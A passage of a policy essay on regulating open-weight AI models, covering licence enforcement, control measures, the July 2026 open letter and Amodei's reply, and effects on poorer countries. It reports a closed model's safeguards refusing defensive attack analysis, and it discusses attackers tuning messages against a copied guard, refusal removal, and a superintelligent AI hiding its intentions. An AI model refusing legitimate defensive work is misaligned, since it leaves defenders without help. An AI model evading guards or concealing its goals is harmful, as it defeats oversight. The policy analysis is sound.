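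McDuff and colleagues also examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. About 12 per cent of the licensed models, or nearly 80,000, had restrictions on use, and 61.5 per cent had standard open-source licences. They say the adoption of restricted licences is growing. The number of models with such licences probably is, but the share may have fallen, since earlier work they cite found that it passed 20 per cent within 18 months of mid-2022. Google has moved away from use restrictions. Its *Gemma 4* (2026) announces that the company's latest open models come under Apache 2.0, which has no list of forbidden uses.

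Model makers rarely enforce their terms of use. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that companies had suspended some accounts but none had sued for damages or an injunction.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that going to court would work. Copyright probably doesn't cover weights, since a court may see them as purely functional, and a developer that owns no rights in the weights may have nothing to license. The developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but federal copyright law may override state contract claims that would in effect recreate copyright protection. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it, which may not include someone who got the weights from a friend.

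Even with a strong legal claim, a developer would first have to learn that someone had broken the terms. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking this as "severely lacking".

The restrictions also tend to disappear as people build on a model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) follows licences from models into the software that uses them. Only 0.4 per cent of specialised machine-learning licences survived that step, compared with 91.9 per cent of permissive ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about 2 million models, finds a similar pattern between models and their derivatives. These studies compare licence labels, so they don't measure misuse. A programmer can put a permissive licence on their own code while the model inside keeps its original terms. They may never do anything those terms forbid, but the next person who downloads the software may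 not find out that the restrictions exist.

Hosts can enforce licence terms that developers haven't taken to court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face removed models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, including one named "XiJinPing Singing", and that its staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence. However, this is weak evidence that hosts will catch the uses that governments worry about.

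*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) recommends that owners who need users to comply combine a restrictive licence with contracts or gated access, where people must apply for the files. This should work better than a licence alone, because the owner then knows who has the model and what they agreed to. But the open-source definition doesn't even allow a licence to require users to click "accept", so making a restriction easier to enforce usually takes the model further from open source.

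Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses are unacceptable. This also fits the open-source definition better, since the definition limits what licences can forbid, not what the law can. California combines legislation and licensing by requiring certain responsible-use terms to accompany models. The requirement will achieve little if courts won't enforce the terms.

### Comparing seven measures with the norms

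| Measure | Open-source definitions | Replication in science | Control of one's own tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free control tools | Fit, if the tools have open licences | Helps | Helps | Compatible |
| Tools on by default | Fit, if operators can remove them | Fine, if researchers record the settings | Fine, if the tools send no data out | Depends on design |
| Licence terms requiring tools | Conflict | Hinders tests without the tools | Conflicts | Conflict |
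| Legal duties on operators | No direct conflict | Fine, if research is exempt | Limits some uses | Depends on design |
| Staged access | Conflict until the last stage | Possible early, if independent researchers get access | Conflicts until the last stage | Depends on design |
| Testing before release | No direct conflict | Helps, if the results are public | Little effect after release | Depends on design |
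| Prohibition | Conflict | Conflicts, apart from supervised access | Conflicts | Conflict, for the banned models |

Open-source software must let operators remove its controls, but this reduces safety little when the controls are on by default. Careless operators mostly won't bother to remove them, and malicious ones would find a way to remove even locked controls. Locking them would mainly annoy careful operators who had a good reason to change them.

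A licence that required operators to run a particular guard model would break two of the definition's rules, because it would restrict how people use the model and depend on an individual technology. But the definition lets a licence require altered versions to carry a different name or version number. A developer could therefore forbid anyone to distribute a copy with its refusals removed under the original name. People could still make such copies, but a small firm would be less likely to download one by mistake.

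Legal duties on operators fit norms of openness best when they depend on what an agent can do. If a duty applies only once an agent can pay out 500 euros a day, everyone remains free to download, study and alter the model. A law that made people register before downloading any model would be much harder to reconcile with the freedom to use models without asking permission.

Testing before release is easy to accept for a finished model, because nobody outside the company has it yet. It fits less well with projects that develop a model in public. The AI definition lists intermediate versions of the weights as something a developer might publish, and requiring a test before each release could stop such a project. People who share modified models would face the same problem if every small change needed a test. The law could set a few fixed points for testing during a training run, and require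 tests of the original model with its refusals removed. Those tests would cover much of what a cheap modification could do, so the law could exempt most people who modify models.

Staged access is easier to defend if it has an end date, because without one the model stays closed to all but a few outsiders. During the early stages, the developer can satisfy most of the scientific norm of openness by admitting researchers it didn't choose and letting them publish what they find.

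A prohibition conflicts with the open-source definitions because they have no exception for catastrophic harm. Scientists have sometimes accepted such an exception. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to omit details of experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets, though it approved revised versions of both papers the next year. People who value replication may therefore accept a narrow ban more readily than people who want full control of their own tools.

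### Should the control tools be open?

Control tools benefit from being open. A firm can check that an open monitor isn't sending customers' emails elsewhere, and researchers can measure how often a guard is wrong. Harsh and colleagues could compare 14 guards on the same prompts because anyone could download the guards. If the original developer stops maintaining a tool, someone else can take over.

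But attackers can practise on their own copy of a guard. If the guard catches 99 per cent of an attacker's messages, an attacker without a copy would set off an average of 99 alarms before one message got through. An attacker with a copy can use it to find a message that gets through, and need not set off any alarms.

Permissions, isolation and logging don't depend on judging text, so the makers of those tools can publish everything with little risk. The case for publishing a guard model is weaker, but publication still seems better for small operators, who would otherwise usually have to send their messages to a company's server and trust its claims. They can regain some secrecy by keeping their own policy, alarm settings and test messages private, or by adding a second guard.

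Full openness creates a more serious problem for protections inside the model. A developer that filters dangerous material out of its training data must publish the filtering code to meet the Open Source AI Definition. An attacker could run that code on public documents, collect what it rejects, and train the model on that material. Researchers need the same code to check whether the filter worked. A developer worried about biological weapons might reasonably share the code only with vetted researchers, but its model would then not count as open source.

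### The letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026 these questions became a public dispute, after Kimi K3 led American officials to consider restricting Chinese open models. On 22 July more than 200 start-ups wrote to two senior officials to oppose a ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later 25 companies signed the better-known letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). That letter had 235 signatories on 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and more than 270 the next day.

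The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find more flaws than one company can. They also consider it dangerous to rely on a few closed models, since each is a single point of failure. They ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and tests, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

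Most of the signatories have something to gain. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to anyone who runs a model, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers, and Hugging Face hosts models. Many others build products on models and want them to be cheap. The head of AI at Replit, a signatory that makes programming tools, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent. A few signatories, such as the Linux Foundation, are non-profits. OpenAI signed late, although Axios had reported that OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open models. It could do both because the letter opposes only "premature" restrictions, and each signatory can decide what that means.

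Anthropic didn't sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply saying the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He made three requests instead.

| Request | Amodei's reason | What Anthropic might gain |
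|---|---|---|
| Keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China | Authoritarian governments need them to build stronger models than America's | Slower Chinese competitors |
| Stop large-scale distillation | It helps Chinese developers catch up with less computing power | Rivals can't copy its models so easily |
| Test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release | Tests can reveal cyber, biological and alignment dangers | The costs may weigh more on smaller rivals |

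Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. The suspicion is natural, since Anthropic sells closed models and was preparing to go public. Amodei admits that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but says this was never his goal. Mandatory testing would at least apply to Anthropic too. The company had also supported a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests every six months, which went further than the version OpenAI endorsed.

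The two sides agree on more than the publicity suggested. Amodei accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control, and increase competition at least for some uses. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. That may soon no longer apply to the best open models, since Alexander reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Both sides also want targeted rules against the improper copying of closed models, although the signatories are keener to protect ordinary distillation.

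The signatories and Amodei disagree mainly about whether openness favours defenders. The signatories think it broadens defence, while Amodei finds it at least as likely that wide access will help attackers more. Each could be right about their own example. Amodei's is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. The signatories' example is computer security, where a defender can sometimes use the same model to find and repair a flaw before anyone exploits it.

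The July attack on Hugging Face supports the signatories less clearly than it seems to. According to a CNBC report, republished by Formosa Deportiva as *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5. The model's safeguards couldn't identify the work as defensive, so the company switched to the open GLM-5.2 and contained the attack quickly. It needed a capable model that would do the analysis, and an open model met that need immediately. A closed developer could largely meet it too by approving trusted defenders, though they would have to get approval before an attack and let the developer see sensitive data.

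Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. Testing can show what a model adds to an attack, but the balance between attack and defense also depends on how quickly hospitals install security patches and factories make vaccines. A better experiment would give the same model to attackers and defenders of a simulated network and measure whether break-ins became more or less common, though the results would not apply to biology.

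The signatories also disagree with Amodei about timing. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas he wants tests before any harm occurs.

### Waiting for a first harm

Alexander makes the most careful case for waiting. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but eagerly reacts, perhaps overreacts, once one begins, so campaigners should use their limited influence to push for early action only if the first warning would come too late. He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets that condition, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He thinks crime committed with open models does not, because the harm would grow gradually and governments would act long before it became unbearable.

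He applies this argument even to biological weapons. The median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero, and most of the usual agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't spread widely enough to kill huge numbers. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An AI-assisted anthrax mailing might then kill two people, and the government would panic and ban everything. He also thinks that campaigners who demanded a ban now would lose to a strong and sincere coalition.

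Alexander himself supplies what he considers the strongest counterargument. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one in the short period between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement. Let $\lambda$ be the number of AI-assisted attempts per year, $T$ the length of that period in years, and $q$ the share of attempts that investigators trace to AI. If attempts happen independently, the chance of at least one recognised warning is

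$$1 - e^{-\lambda q T}$$

The values below are invented.

| Attempts per year | Length of period | Share traced to AI | Chance of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 100% | 86% |
| 1 | 1 year | 100% | 63% |
| 1 | 1 year | 50% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 50% | 12% |
| 3 | 1 year | 50% | 78% |

Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, as in the last row, and that hacking alone will get the public's attention. The first reply is plausible but uncertain. The second works only if a wave of hacking would lead governments to restrict models for their biological abilities too.

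His argument has another weakness that applies especially to open weights. A ban imposed after the first deaths couldn't recall models already published, including any released while the attackers prepared and legislators debated.

Alexander is advising campaigners on where to use their influence, not on what a legislature should do if it is willing to act. He doesn't object to good policies that happen to restrict open models. A legislature that wants to avoid a premature ban could now pass a law that takes effect only when a model fails a specified test. Its members would debate the test while they were calm, and the restriction could start before anyone had died.

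### Countries without their own laboratories

Most of this debate took place among American companies, but restrictions on open weights would also affect countries that can't train powerful models. Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open Weight Paradox* that restricting weights may move the risk elsewhere without reducing it. He expects that if people lose legal access and have no supervised alternative, some will use models secretly and others will turn to suppliers outside Western regulation. Their governments would also become more dependent on foreign cloud companies.

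The evidence that risk would move is indirect. Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that people evade controls on chips, which are valuable and scarce, and suggests they would also evade controls on files that cost nothing to copy, but it doesn't show how many would. The Gartner survey he also cites wasn't about open models. Hugging Face grew to more than two million models while most weights were freely available, so restricting weights can't have caused that growth.

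None of these figures measures how risk changes when a government restricts weights. Even if half of the users moved to hidden channels, total harm could still fall if the other half stopped, or rise if the hidden half were the dangerous ones. The June order against Anthropic offers a possible test, since Anthropic's customers lost Fable for 19 days. Cloud companies could check how many of those customers switched to open models or foreign services, and how many came back. Fable is a closed model, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would at least measure how people respond to losing access. Gomes makes only a conditional claim, and accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks where a model has extreme capabilities.

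Gomes's evidence of dependence is stronger. According to research he cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions (clusters of data centres from which cloud companies serve customers), and only 30 of those offer the chips used for AI. China and the United States have 49 regions with such chips, and the other 28 countries have 52 in total. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in AI clusters. Prices for using models have fallen steeply, but Gomes points out that a country paying a foreign company to use its model cheaply still can't adapt the model to its own languages and institutions, and has to send its data abroad.

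For such countries the most useful open models are probably small ones that run on ordinary servers. A health ministry without AI chips can't run Kimi K3 even if the law allows it. Restricting only the most powerful models would therefore do little harm to poorer countries today, while a low threshold based on size or training compute could take away models they depend on. Even a narrow restriction will do more harm as hardware improves and today's largest models become practical to run locally.

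Gomes's preferred alternative is the chip-based checks described earlier, which countries would oversee jointly. He acknowledges that governments could abuse the checks for surveillance or to shut off computing they dislike, and he wants several parties to approve any shutdown. He also discusses a simpler option, subsidised access through monitored cloud services. A government that restricts a model could offer this access to foreign universities and public bodies on the same terms as its own. These institutions could use the model but would still depend on a foreign government that could withdraw access.
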